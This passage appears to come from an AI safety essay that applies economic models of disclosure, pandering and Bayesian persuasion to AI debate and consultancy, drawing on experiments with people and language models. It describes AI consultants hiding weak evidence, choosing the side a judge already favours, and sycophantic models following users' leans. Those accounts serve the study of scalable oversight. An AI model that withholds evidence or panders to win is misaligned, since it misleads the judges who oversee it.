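Companies, unlike Grossman's seller, withhold a lot of information. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Smith derives the equilibrium of this model in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and the same steps work for a consultant.

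Suppose there is a 50% chance that the consultant has checkable evidence for its answer, and that the strength of any such evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The consultant tries to maximize the judge's estimate of this strength. If it has no evidence, it has to stay silent, and a judge who knew this would value its answer at the average, 0.5. If it has evidence, it shows anything stronger than some threshold T and hides the rest.

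When the judge meets silence, there are two possibilities. The consultant has no evidence, with probability 0.5 and an average value of 0.5, or it is hiding evidence, with probability 0.5T and an average value of T/2. The value of silence is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5T) = (1 + T²) / (2(1 + T))

A consultant whose evidence is worth exactly T must do equally well by showing or hiding it, so this value has to equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

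The consultant thus hides any evidence weaker than 0.41. It is silent on about 71% of questions, and in 29% of those silences it is hiding evidence. After a silence, the judge should lower the answer's value from 0.5 to 0.41, which is still far above the 0 that full unraveling would imply. Smith notes that this equilibrium value is the lowest that silence can have under any disclosure policy, so a judge who valued silence at 0.2 would be too sceptical whatever rule the consultant was following.

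If p is the chance that the consultant has no evidence, the same calculation gives T = √p/(1 + √p).

| Chance that the consultant has no evidence | Threshold, and value of silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

If the judge thinks there is even a 1% chance that the consultant found nothing, the consultant can hide the weakest 9% of its evidence.

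In debate and consultancy, this doubt comes mainly from limits on search. An AI that has skimmed a long document, or had only a few minutes to search a large body of code, may really have found nothing. Milgrom knew that his result excludes this case, because his buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that a better model would make the number of facts random and impossible to check.

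Limits on search also reduce how much the judge can infer about an undefended side. In the two-case example, suppose that on half of all questions the consultant finds only one case, equally likely to be either, and has to defend it. The judge again sees a case for A worth 0.6. The consultant may have compared both cases, which has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or found only the case for A, which has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The judge expects B's case to be worth 0.3 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.39. The consultant's choice therefore lowers the judge's estimate for B from 0.5 to 0.39 instead of to 0.3, a little more than half the earlier drop.

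### Costs, word limits and judges who miss the omission

A sender may also withhold evidence because showing it reduces the sender's payoff. Smith traces this version to work by Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. Suppose the sender always has evidence, its value is again uniform between 0 and 1, and showing it reduces the sender's payoff by c. The sender discloses evidence worth more than T, where T − c equals the average value of what stays hidden, T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, the sender hides anything below 0.2, and the judge should value silence at 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, the sender never discloses.

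If each speech in a debate has a word limit, a debater may drop a moderately good quotation to make room for an explanation. The judge should then take its absence as a sign that the quotation wasn't worth the space, a much milder inference than assuming the worst.

Milgrom's result for a buyer with limited attention shows how much a judge can still infer. Suppose a consultant has ten quotations, whose strengths are independent and uniform from 0 to 1, and room for only two. The consultant shows the best two, worth 0.9 and 0.8. The other eight must be below 0.8, so the judge should expect them to average 0.4. That is only slightly lower than the 0.5 the judge would otherwise have expected, and the inference requires knowing that there were ten. A judge who can't see the source doesn't know whether the two quotations are all it contains or the best of fifty.

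Other judges know that something is missing but draw no conclusion from it. Suppose there are no costs and the judges are certain that the consultant has evidence. A share n of them value silence at the average, 0.5, and the rest correctly value it at T/2, where T is the strength below which the consultant hides evidence. Silence is then worth 0.5n + (1 − n)T/2 to the consultant on average, and setting this equal to T gives T = n/(1 + n). If half the judges are naive, the consultant hides all evidence weaker than 1/3. The sceptical judges aren't fooled, but they too see less evidence than they would if every judge were sceptical.

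A judge can make the same mistake about a choice of side. A judge who thinks a coin toss assigned the consultant to A will expect 0.5 for B even if the consultant chose A.

### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had people play a game in which a number from 1 to 5 represented quality. In each round a computer drew a number and showed it only to the sender, who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more the higher the guess. Everyone knew these rules. The game therefore met all the conditions for unraveling except, possibly, a sceptical receiver. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

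The main sessions had 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One group kept the same roles throughout and received no feedback. A second group switched roles at random, also without feedback. A third group switched roles and learned the secret number after every round.

Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but most hid a 2. The table gives the averages over all 45 rounds.

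| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

A guess of 1 would have been too sceptical, since some silent senders held a 2 or a 3. The fair benchmark is the true average among silent senders, which receivers without feedback overestimated by about half a point. If receivers had learned nothing from silence, they should have guessed 3. In both groups without feedback, they moved only 60% of the way from 3 to the true average, compared with 84% in the group with feedback.

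The receivers erred because they misjudged the senders. Asked afterwards how often senders had reported a 2, they gave average estimates between 27% and 32%, well below the true rates, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender held a 2. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses quite accurately and profited from hiding a 2. The profit was small, partly because receivers often guessed a little above 2 even when a sender showed them the 2.

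Higher stakes made no statistically significant difference to receivers' losses. In an extra round that paid ten times as much, they lost 9% of what they could have earned, compared with 11% before. In further sessions with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.42, while the true average was 2.62.

Learning the answer after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds, the group with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after a silence, and the true average was 1.46. Summary statistics had no such effect. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the players who had switched roles without feedback how often senders in their session had reported each number. These players' average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the statistics and 2.17 in the five rounds after. In the version published in 2021, Jin and colleagues stress that many receivers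 are insufficiently sceptical when they don't get repeated feedback.

A judge who supervises an AI on questions that nobody else can answer is most like the groups without feedback, because the judge may never find out what the AI left out or how strong the case for the other answer was. If judges adjusted for the AI's choice of side as incompletely as these receivers adjusted for silence, they would expect about 0.38 for the undefended answer in the two-case example, where 0.3 is correct. The same percentage may not carry over, and inferring the strength of a rival case may well be harder than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

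Some earlier experiments supported the theory better. According to Jin and colleagues, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey found in 1989 that information unraveled when sellers could disclose an asset's quality before buyers bid for it at auction. Jin and colleagues think auctions introduce other biases that may affect what sellers disclose, so their own experiment had a single receiver make a simple guess. Evidence from outside the laboratory is closer to their own result. Film studios sometimes keep a weak film from critics until it opens, and Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in 2012 that audiences don't fully take this into account.

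### Language models as senders and receivers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models on the plain disclosure game, though two come close. In that game, evidence is free to show, the receiver knows that the sender has it, and the receiver has to interpret the sender's silence.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models acting as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The court received the prosecution's evidence over three rounds, in an order that favoured either conviction or acquittal. By the last round it had seen all of that evidence, so the experiment can show how models respond to the order of evidence but not what they infer when evidence is withheld.

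MixTalk, the game in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), does let the sender omit facts. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver can check half of them with tools. The sender writes a message and loses some of its payoff for each fact it states. The receiver checks a few claims and then estimates every fact, including those the message left out. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, played both roles.

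Mahmud and colleagues defined a receiver's pessimism as how far below the prior average it rated the omitted facts, weighted by importance. In the games with 12 facts, pessimism ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 on a scale where all the facts together have a weight of 1. In the games with 24 facts, senders left out between 50% and 77% of the facts by weight, yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini had pessimism scores between −0.02 and 0. On average, these receivers treated an omitted fact as no worse than a typical one.

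Receivers had some reason not to assume the worst about omitted facts. A sender who pays for each statement may leave out a fact just to save money. The sender also wanted the receiver to be accurate about some facts, so silence about those was no reason for pessimism. Receivers did respond to silence to some extent. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most as a sender, and Mahmud and colleagues attribute its poor results in that role partly to the pessimism and disbelief it provoked.

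They also ran a version with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, in which the receiver automatically saw the true value of any fact the sender disclosed. Grok largely stopped making false claims and began to leave out unfavourable facts, much as a sender facing a naive receiver would. GPT-5-mini was less pessimistic about omissions in this version than when it couldn't check anything. The theory of unraveling predicts the opposite, because an omission is most suspicious when the sender could have proved a favourable fact simply by stating it.

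## When the choice follows the judge's opinion

Judges often have an opinion before the session starts. An AI that knows or can guess this opinion may win more often by defending the answer the judge already favours than by defending the one with the stronger case. An adviser panders when it recommends the option the judge is more willing to accept instead of the one it believes is better.

### A choice that repeats what the judge thinks

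Suppose the judge favours A on every question of some kind, and A is right on 80% of them. A consultant wins 90% of the time when it defends A and 50% when it defends B, whichever answer is right. If it always defends the right answer, it wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. If it always defends A, it wins 90%, so an AI rewarded for winning does better by always defending A.

This consultant defends the right answer on 80% of questions, but its choice gives the judge no evidence because it always defends the same answer. The judge's odds on A should stay at 4 to 1.

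A judge who misreads the choice is worse off than one who ignores it. If the judge mistakes this consultant for the honest one whose choice had a ratio of 5.25, their odds on A rise from 4 to 21, a probability of 95%. On one question in five, the judge is 95% sure of a wrong answer and has less reason than before to check it.

True answers may be easier to defend, as Roger's convincingness condition requires, but the consultant will defend B when it is right only if this advantage is larger than the judge's bias. Suppose being right adds t percentage points to an answer's chance of winning. Defending B when it is right then wins 50 + t percent of the time, while defending A still wins 90 percent, so the consultant defends B only if t is above 40.

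The result changes if some consultants are honest. Suppose one in ten always defends the right answer and the rest pander by defending A, the answer the judge favors. Then consultants defend B only when it is right, so a choice of B is conclusive, while a choice of A has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. An AI's choice is therefore much stronger evidence when it contradicts the judge's known opinion than when it matches it. But if the judge responded by accepting B whenever a consultant defended it, the panderers would have a reason to defend B too, and the choice would no longer be conclusive.

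### Advisers who want the better option

The consultant in this example cares only about winning. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) showed that an adviser may pander even when it wants the better option to win. The adviser in that paper knows the values of two projects and gets the same benefit from either project as the decision maker does. They disagree only about an outside option, such as funding neither project, which is worth something to the decision maker and nothing to the adviser. The adviser's recommendation is cheap talk.

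Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011) give a numerical example in their slides of the same title. Project 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from 1/3 to 4/3, and project 2 anything from 0 to 1. If the adviser always recommends the better project, a recommended project 1 is worth 0.91 on average, and a recommended project 2 is worth 0.78. If the decision maker has an outside option worth 0.7, they would accept either recommendation, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If the outside option is worth 0.8, they would accept project 1 but refuse project 2. The adviser gets nothing from a refusal, so it would start recommending project 1 even when project 2 was better for both of them.

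Some of the advice is still honest. Suppose the decision maker accepts a recommendation of project 2 with probability q. The adviser then recommends project 2 only if q times its value exceeds the value of project 1. Because the adviser is more selective, project 2's average value when recommended rises to (2 + 1/(3q))/3. In equilibrium, this average equals the value of the outside option, so the decision maker is willing to accept the recommendation some of the time and refuse it the rest.

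For an outside option of 0.8, q is 5/6, so the adviser recommends project 2 only when it is worth at least 20% more than project 1. Project 2 is better in 22% of cases, but the adviser recommends it in only 15%. The table shows the same calculation for other values. Its last column compares how often the adviser recommends project 1 when it is better and when it is worse.

| Value of outside option | Lead that project 2 needs | Chance that the decision maker accepts project 2 | Adviser recommends 1 when 2 is better | Likelihood ratio of recommending 1 |
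|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 or less | none | 100% | 0% | unlimited |
| 0.80 | 20% | 83% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 0.82 | 38% | 72% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 0.84 | 56% | 64% | 67% | 1.5 |

The adviser recommends project 2 only when it is better, so that recommendation remains conclusive throughout. Above about 0.85, the decision maker always takes the outside option, because the adviser would have to recommend project 1 in so many cases where it was worse that project 1 wouldn't be worth accepting.

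An adviser panders towards the option that looks better once recommended, which isn't always the one that looked better beforehand. In another example from the slides, a department recommends one of two job candidates to a dean. The candidate from Stanford is worth between 2 and 3, and the one from Ohio State between 1 and 3. The Stanford candidate is better on average, but the Ohio State candidate has to be very good to beat the other. If the department recommended honestly, the dean would therefore expect the Ohio State candidate to be worth about 2.7 when recommended, and the Stanford candidate about 2.6. So the department panders towards the Ohio State candidate.

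### The judge's outside option

In debate or consultancy, the closest equivalent to the outside option is a judge who can pass the question to an expert instead of deciding. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance and the consultant honestly defends its own answer, which is right 84% of the time. If the consultant defends A, the judge's confidence in A rises to 95%, but if it defends B, confidence in B rises only to 57%. A judge who calls the expert when less than 75% sure would accept A if the consultant defends A but call the expert if it defends B, so the consultant has a reason to pander.

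In most experiments, however, the judge must pick A or B, so refusing B means choosing A. The judge's own opinion then serves as the outside option. Arguments aside, an honest choice of B changes the verdict only if the consultant's accuracy exceeds the judge's confidence in A. A judge who is 80% sure of A will switch to B. A judge who is 90% sure will raise the probability of B only to 37% and stay with A, so defending B before this judge never wins. If the reward is the judge's probability instead of a win or a loss, even a slight lean towards A causes pandering.

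The analogy is loose because an outside option keeps its value whatever the adviser says, whereas a judge who loses confidence in A must gain confidence in B. The advisers also have different motives. Che and colleagues point out that their results depend on the adviser weighing the chance of acceptance against the value of the project, which is why their adviser still recommends project 2 when it is much better. An AI rewarded only for winning would recommend project 1 whenever the decision maker was even slightly more willing to accept it.

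This difference also matters for a remedy they propose. In their model, the decision maker does better by handing the whole decision to the adviser than by listening to an adviser who panders, because an adviser certain of acceptance can name the better project. Roger's user delegates in much the same way by taking the trained consultant's side as the final answer. But the consultant learned to choose sides from a judge's verdicts, so it may keep pandering when there is no longer a judge.

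### Yes-men

Pandering can also arise because the judge has only their own opinion to grade the AI against. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, described how workers in firms conform to their supervisors' opinions if their pay depends on the supervisors' subjective evaluations. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model using a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can estimate it more accurately by working harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate of their own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by paying the worker more for reporting a number closer to the boss's estimate.

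This encourages effort, because a careful report will usually be closer to the boss's estimate than a careless one. But it also rewards a worker who finds out the boss's estimate and just repeats it, in which case the boss learns nothing. A judge who scores answers to questions that nobody can check is in the boss's position.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better by giving up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) countered that a well-designed contract can get a worker to both make an effort and report truthfully.

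The blog raises a different objection. In Prendergast's model, bosses should hide their opinions for as long as possible, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The blog suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

A judge in consultancy can avoid stating an opinion before the AI has chosen its side. Che and colleagues found that it may be better still not to form one. Suppose two projects look identical until a public signal makes one look better, without changing the expected quality of whichever one is actually better. A decision maker never gains by seeing that signal, and sometimes loses, because the adviser may then pander by recommending the project that looks better.

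### Judges who check surprising answers

A judge can cause pandering without rewarding agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a user who asks an AI for an estimate without knowing how reliable it is on her topic. The company behind the AI wants it to seem as reliable as advertised. A more reliable source relies more on its own evidence and less on what everyone already believed, so its estimates tend to be further from the user's prior opinion. An AI that is less reliable than advertised can therefore seem more reliable by exaggerating that distance, which is the opposite of pandering. Checking every answer equally often reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it.

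If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to move some of the AI's answers towards her opinion, where she is less likely to check them. This is because a check tends to hurt a less reliable AI, whose answers are usually further from the truth. A judge who questions a consultant harder for defending the unexpected side could encourage pandering in the same way.

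When there are only two possible answers, a concern for reputation is enough to cause pandering even if the judge never checks, a result Cheng and Reshidi attribute to Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006). On questions where A is right 80% of the time, a consultant that is always right defends B 20% of the time. An honest consultant that is right 84% of the time defends B about 30% of the time (0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 16%). Defending B therefore suggests a less reliable consultant, so a consultant that wants to seem reliable has a reason to defend A even when it believes B.

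### Students who advised a client with a favourite

Chung and Harbaugh also tested pandering with the students from their experiment on unequal commissions. The consultant again recommended one of two projects, and earned $8 if the client took either project. The client's alternative was worth a random amount between $0 and $10.

In the baseline, the better project was worth $10 to the client and the other was worth nothing. In the test of pandering, A was still worth $10 when it was the better project, but B was worth only $5 when it was better. The consultant's pay stayed the same. The percentages in the table come from the last five of the ten rounds in each condition.

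| | Equal values | Client favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants recommended A when B was better | 11% | 62% |
| Consultants recommended B when A was better | 10% | 3% |
| Clients accepted a recommendation of A | 81% | 58% |
| Clients accepted a recommendation of B | 76% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio of recommending A | 8 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of recommending B | 9 | 13 |

Consultants with no stake in A thus recommended it most of the times when it was worthless to the client. Their recommendation of A lost most of its value as evidence, while a recommendation of B became, if anything, more informative. Under pure cheap talk, the advice would have been even worse because every consultant would always have recommended A, but many students were again reluctant to lie.

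The client's preference distorted the advice even more than a double commission on A, which led to false recommendations of A in 41% of cases. The order of the conditions may explain part of this difference, because the students did the pandering condition last and some had learned in the previous condition that misleading a client could be profitable.

The clients took several rounds to become suspicious of recommendations for A, but by the end they discounted them by about the right amount. Given how often consultants lied, to earn the most, clients should have accepted A 61% of the time and B 46% of the time, which is close to what they did. Their scepticism kept them from overrating A, but it didn't help them identify which recommendations for A were honest.

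### Models that choose the judge's side

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* is the most direct test of whether language models choose their side to suit the judge. Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The screening for stable beliefs described earlier left 145 questions.

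The description of the judge depended on the model's belief. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. In the prompt, the model was told that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and was asked which position it would defend.

When the prompt described the judge this way, all four models frequently gave up the position they had taken earlier. They rarely did so when the prompt included the instruction to win but not the description. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The instruction to win was therefore not enough to separate the models' choices from their beliefs without a description of the judge's opinion.

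Facing an opponent had no consistent effect on how often the models switched. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue against them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Carro and colleagues had expected more switching in debate.

The researchers used Elo ratings to measure how much better the models argued for their own beliefs than against them. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their beliefs. In debates where the speakers took turns, o3 had an overall rating of 108 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 6. Their ratings were almost equal when both argued for what they believed, so Claude's lower overall rating came mainly from debates where it argued against its beliefs. In consultancy, models also won more often when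 they believed the position they argued for, whether they chose it or the experimenters assigned it.

Choosing the judge's side looks like a mistake if models argue better for their own beliefs, but the experiment can't show whether switching would have helped with a judge who really held the views described in the prompt. The debaters chose positions and wrote arguments to please that fictional judge. The actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no persona and was instructed to be objective.

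The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may also have shared the debaters' beliefs. It tended to choose the same position on a question whichever models were arguing, on average 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% in debate. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in this. They had kept only questions on which every debater held a steady view, and many of these have a conventional answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. If Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the conventional answer too, a model that argued for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's. Some of the apparent advantage of arguing sincerely would then come from agreeing with the judge, and a model facing a judge who really disagreed might have won more often by switching to the judge's side.

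The study shows that the models' choice of side stopped being a reliable guide to their beliefs once they knew what the judge was supposed to think. It can't measure how often they gave up a true answer for a false one, because the questions had no correct answers.

### How far newer models follow the user

More recent experiments suggest this tendency depends heavily on the model. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and made each model choose a side to establish its own position. When asked for the strongest case for a given side, all six argued for either one at nearly full strength, with almost no sign of their own position. The experiment measured how firmly a text supports a side, not whether it persuades anyone, so the persuasive advantage that Carro and colleagues found could still exist.

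The models differed much more when a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's lean. Grok 4.6 was more likely to push its own view, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no overall verdict in about 88% of their replies. If the models behaved this way when acting as consultants, Grok's choice of side would be good evidence of what it believed, while Ministral's would be almost no evidence.

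A model that followed the user could still have a position of its own. Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect whether the model agreed with the user. On public policy, Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, so its advice didn't show which side it took when forced to choose. The probe could still identify that side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

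Models show a similar spread on factual claims. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models on 349 propositions, with prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced but gave no new evidence. The score measures how far a model's expressed belief moves with the user's, in log odds. A score of 100 would mean that it moves just as far. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 and GLM-5.2, the highest of the leading models, scored 28. If one user thinks a claim is 20% likely and another thinks it is 80% likely, a model that scores 28 might express 40% confidence to the first and 60% to the second.

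Every model scored higher when the user gave it a task that assumed the claim was true than when the user discussed the claim with it. GLM-5.2 rose to 70, and Claude Fable 5 to 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report recommending that a patient go home. A consultant also works under an instruction, so it may follow a judge more than its score in conversation suggests.

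Users can correct for some kinds of pandering. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models advice as the truth plus random error plus a shift towards what the user already thinks. A user who knows the average size of the shift can subtract it and still learn from the advice, while one who underestimates it corrects too little. Subtracting the shift works because the advice is a number that still varies with the truth. A consultant that always defends the judge's favourite sends the same message whichever answer is right, so no correction can recover the truth from it.

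## Bayesian persuasion: a consultant with a fixed policy

The advisers in the previous sections decide what to say after they learn the facts. Training, by contrast, fixes how an AI will respond to each question before anyone asks it. Bayesian persuasion is economists' model of a sender who chooses a policy in advance. The policy sets how often the sender will give each message in each possible case, and the receiver knows the policy when reading the message.

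### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before he knows the truth, the prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report all the results.

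Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that makes mistakes in one direction. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
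|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 30 | 0 |
| **Innocent** | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with a guilty report are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts and, by assumption, convicts. The prosecutor therefore wins 60% of cases, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 acquitted ones, an accuracy of 70%, the same as from acquitting everyone. The reports are informative, since a guilty report has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7), or about 2.3, and an innocent report is conclusive. But they don't make the verdicts more accurate, because the 30 correct convictions are offset by 30 wrongful ones.

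The prosecutor gets these convictions only because he can't depart from the policy. If he could say anything he liked after learning the truth, he would call every defendant guilty. Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the judge would then ignore him and acquit everyone.

Such commitment exists outside the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow give two examples. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a sender who can commit does at least as well as one using any other form of communication. With this judge, therefore, no prosecutor can expect to convict more than 60% of defendants, whether he uses cheap talk, checkable evidence or anything else.

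### Obedience and the concave envelope

A policy could use any number of messages, but Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that it is enough to consider policies that only recommend a verdict. The judge responds to each message by convicting or acquitting, so the prosecutor could replace each message with a recommendation of that verdict, and the judge would still reach the same verdict.

The recommendations must meet one requirement, called obedience: the judge must have no reason to do anything other than what the sender recommends. When there are two answers and the judge wants to be right, the recommended answer must be at least as likely as the other one, given that the sender recommended it. If the prosecutor recommends convicting all the guilty and a share x of the innocent, obedience requires:

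0.3 ≥ 0.7x

The largest share he can get away with is therefore x = 3/7.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to find the best policy from a graph. The horizontal axis is the probability the judge assigns to guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff at that probability. His payoff is 0 below 0.5, because the judge acquits, and 1 at 0.5 or above.

The prosecutor's policy splits the judge's initial belief of 0.3 into several possible beliefs, one for each message. These beliefs must average 0.3 when weighted by how often each message occurs. Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so he can choose any beliefs with that average. If he chooses two, his expected payoff is the height, at 0.3, of the straight line between the two corresponding points on the graph.

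The best line runs from a belief of 0, where he gets 0, to a belief of 0.5, where he gets 1. At a belief of 0.3, the line's height is 0.6. The judge must hold a belief of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. These are the frequencies in the table above.

Repeating this for every initial belief gives the concave envelope, the lowest curve that lies on or above the payoff graph and never bends upwards. For the prosecutor, the envelope rises in a straight line to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and then stays flat. If the payoff graph itself never bends upwards, the sender gains nothing by revealing information, and if it never bends downwards, the sender can't do better than to reveal everything.

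### A consultant that wins with either answer

The prosecutor wants one particular verdict, but an open consultant can win with either. Suppose A is right on 70% of questions and the consultant knows the right answer. The judge knows the consultant's policy and must pick A or B.

If the consultant always defends A, its choice tells the judge nothing, so the judge picks A on every question and the consultant always wins. If it always defends the right answer, the judge accepts whatever it defends, and it again always wins. Policies in between do just as well:

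| Consultant's policy | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Likelihood ratio of defending A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defends the right answer | 100% | 100% | unlimited |
| Defends A on a third of the questions where B is right | 100% | 90% | 3 |
| Defends A on two thirds of the questions where B is right | 100% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Always defends A | 100% | 70% | 1 |

The obedience condition gives the complete set of winning policies. Let x be the share of questions with B right on which the consultant defends A, and y the share of questions with A right on which it defends B. The judge will accept B if 0.3(1 − x) ≥ 0.7y, which rearranges to:

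0.3x + 0.7y ≤ 0.3

The left side is the consultant's overall error rate. When this is at most 30%, the judge will also accept A. The consultant can therefore win every time with any error rate from 0% to 30%, and its reward is the same throughout that range. Its payoff is 1 at every belief because it can always defend the more likely answer. The payoff graph is therefore a flat line, which is its own concave envelope, so revealing more information doesn't change the reward.

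Any other preference, however small, can then decide the policy. Suppose the consultant gets a reward of 1 for winning and values a wrong verdict at an extra 0.01. It can win every time with an error rate as high as 30%, so it picks that rate and gets 1.003 on average. Always defending A achieves this however the judge breaks ties, and it is the least informative policy. The prosecutor's policy, with B in place of guilt, also achieves it, but only if a judge who is split 50/50 accepts B. If the consultant instead values a right verdict at an extra 0.01, its best policy is to defend the right answer every time.

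Both consultants have a win rate of 100%, even though one gives the judge the right answer to every question and the other leaves the judge no better informed. A developer who looks only at the win rate can't tell them apart.

A reward equal to the judge's probability, which Roger proposed for open consultancy, works differently here. If the judge knows the policy and updates correctly, the probability they give to the defended answer is the actual chance that it is right. Averaged over all questions, the reward for any policy in the table equals the judge's accuracy, which is 0.7 for always defending A and 1 for always defending the right answer. An extra 0.01 for wrong verdicts no longer matters, because the consultant would mislead only if it valued a wrong verdict at more than 1, the highest reward it could get from the judge.

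This advantage disappears if the judge doesn't know the policy. A judge who is certain that whatever answer the consultant defends is correct gives it a reward of 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the consultant's choice again depends on the extra 0.01.

### The accuracy floor

Even a consultant that strongly prefers wrong verdicts can't push this judge's accuracy below 70%. The proof is short. Let p be the share of questions on which A is right, with p at least one half. After each message m, a judge who updates correctly knows the probability that A is right, P(A|m), and picks the likelier answer. The chance of being right is then at least P(A|m), because the judge could always pick A. Averaged over all messages, accuracy is therefore at least:

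Σ P(m) × P(A|m) = p

The sum equals p because the judge's beliefs must average out to the prior. The same proof holds if each message includes arguments, quotations and answers to questions as well as a choice of side. A judge who follows a recommendation because it is the best choice is on average at least as accurate as one who ignores the consultant and always picks A.

The floor holds only on average, so the judge may still do worse on particular questions. In the courtroom example, the judge uses the investigation to acquit 40 innocent defendants and convict 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones. Without it, the judge would have acquitted all 100. The judge's accuracy is the same either way, but the investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. A judge who thinks it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one would require a higher probability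 of guilt, and the prosecutor would have to design a more accurate investigation.

The proof requires the judge's beliefs to match the real frequencies. Suppose the judge thinks the consultant is right 84% of the time, whichever answer is correct, when it is right only 60% of the time. The judge then gives each choice a likelihood ratio of 5.25. When the consultant defends B, the judge's odds on B rise from 3/7 to 2.25, a probability of 69%, so the judge accepts B. The judge also accepts A whenever the consultant defends it, so the judge's accuracy falls to the consultant's 60%, ten points below the 70% the judge would achieve without the consultant.

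With the correct ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the probability of B would rise only to 39%. The judge would stay with A and keep an accuracy of 70%.

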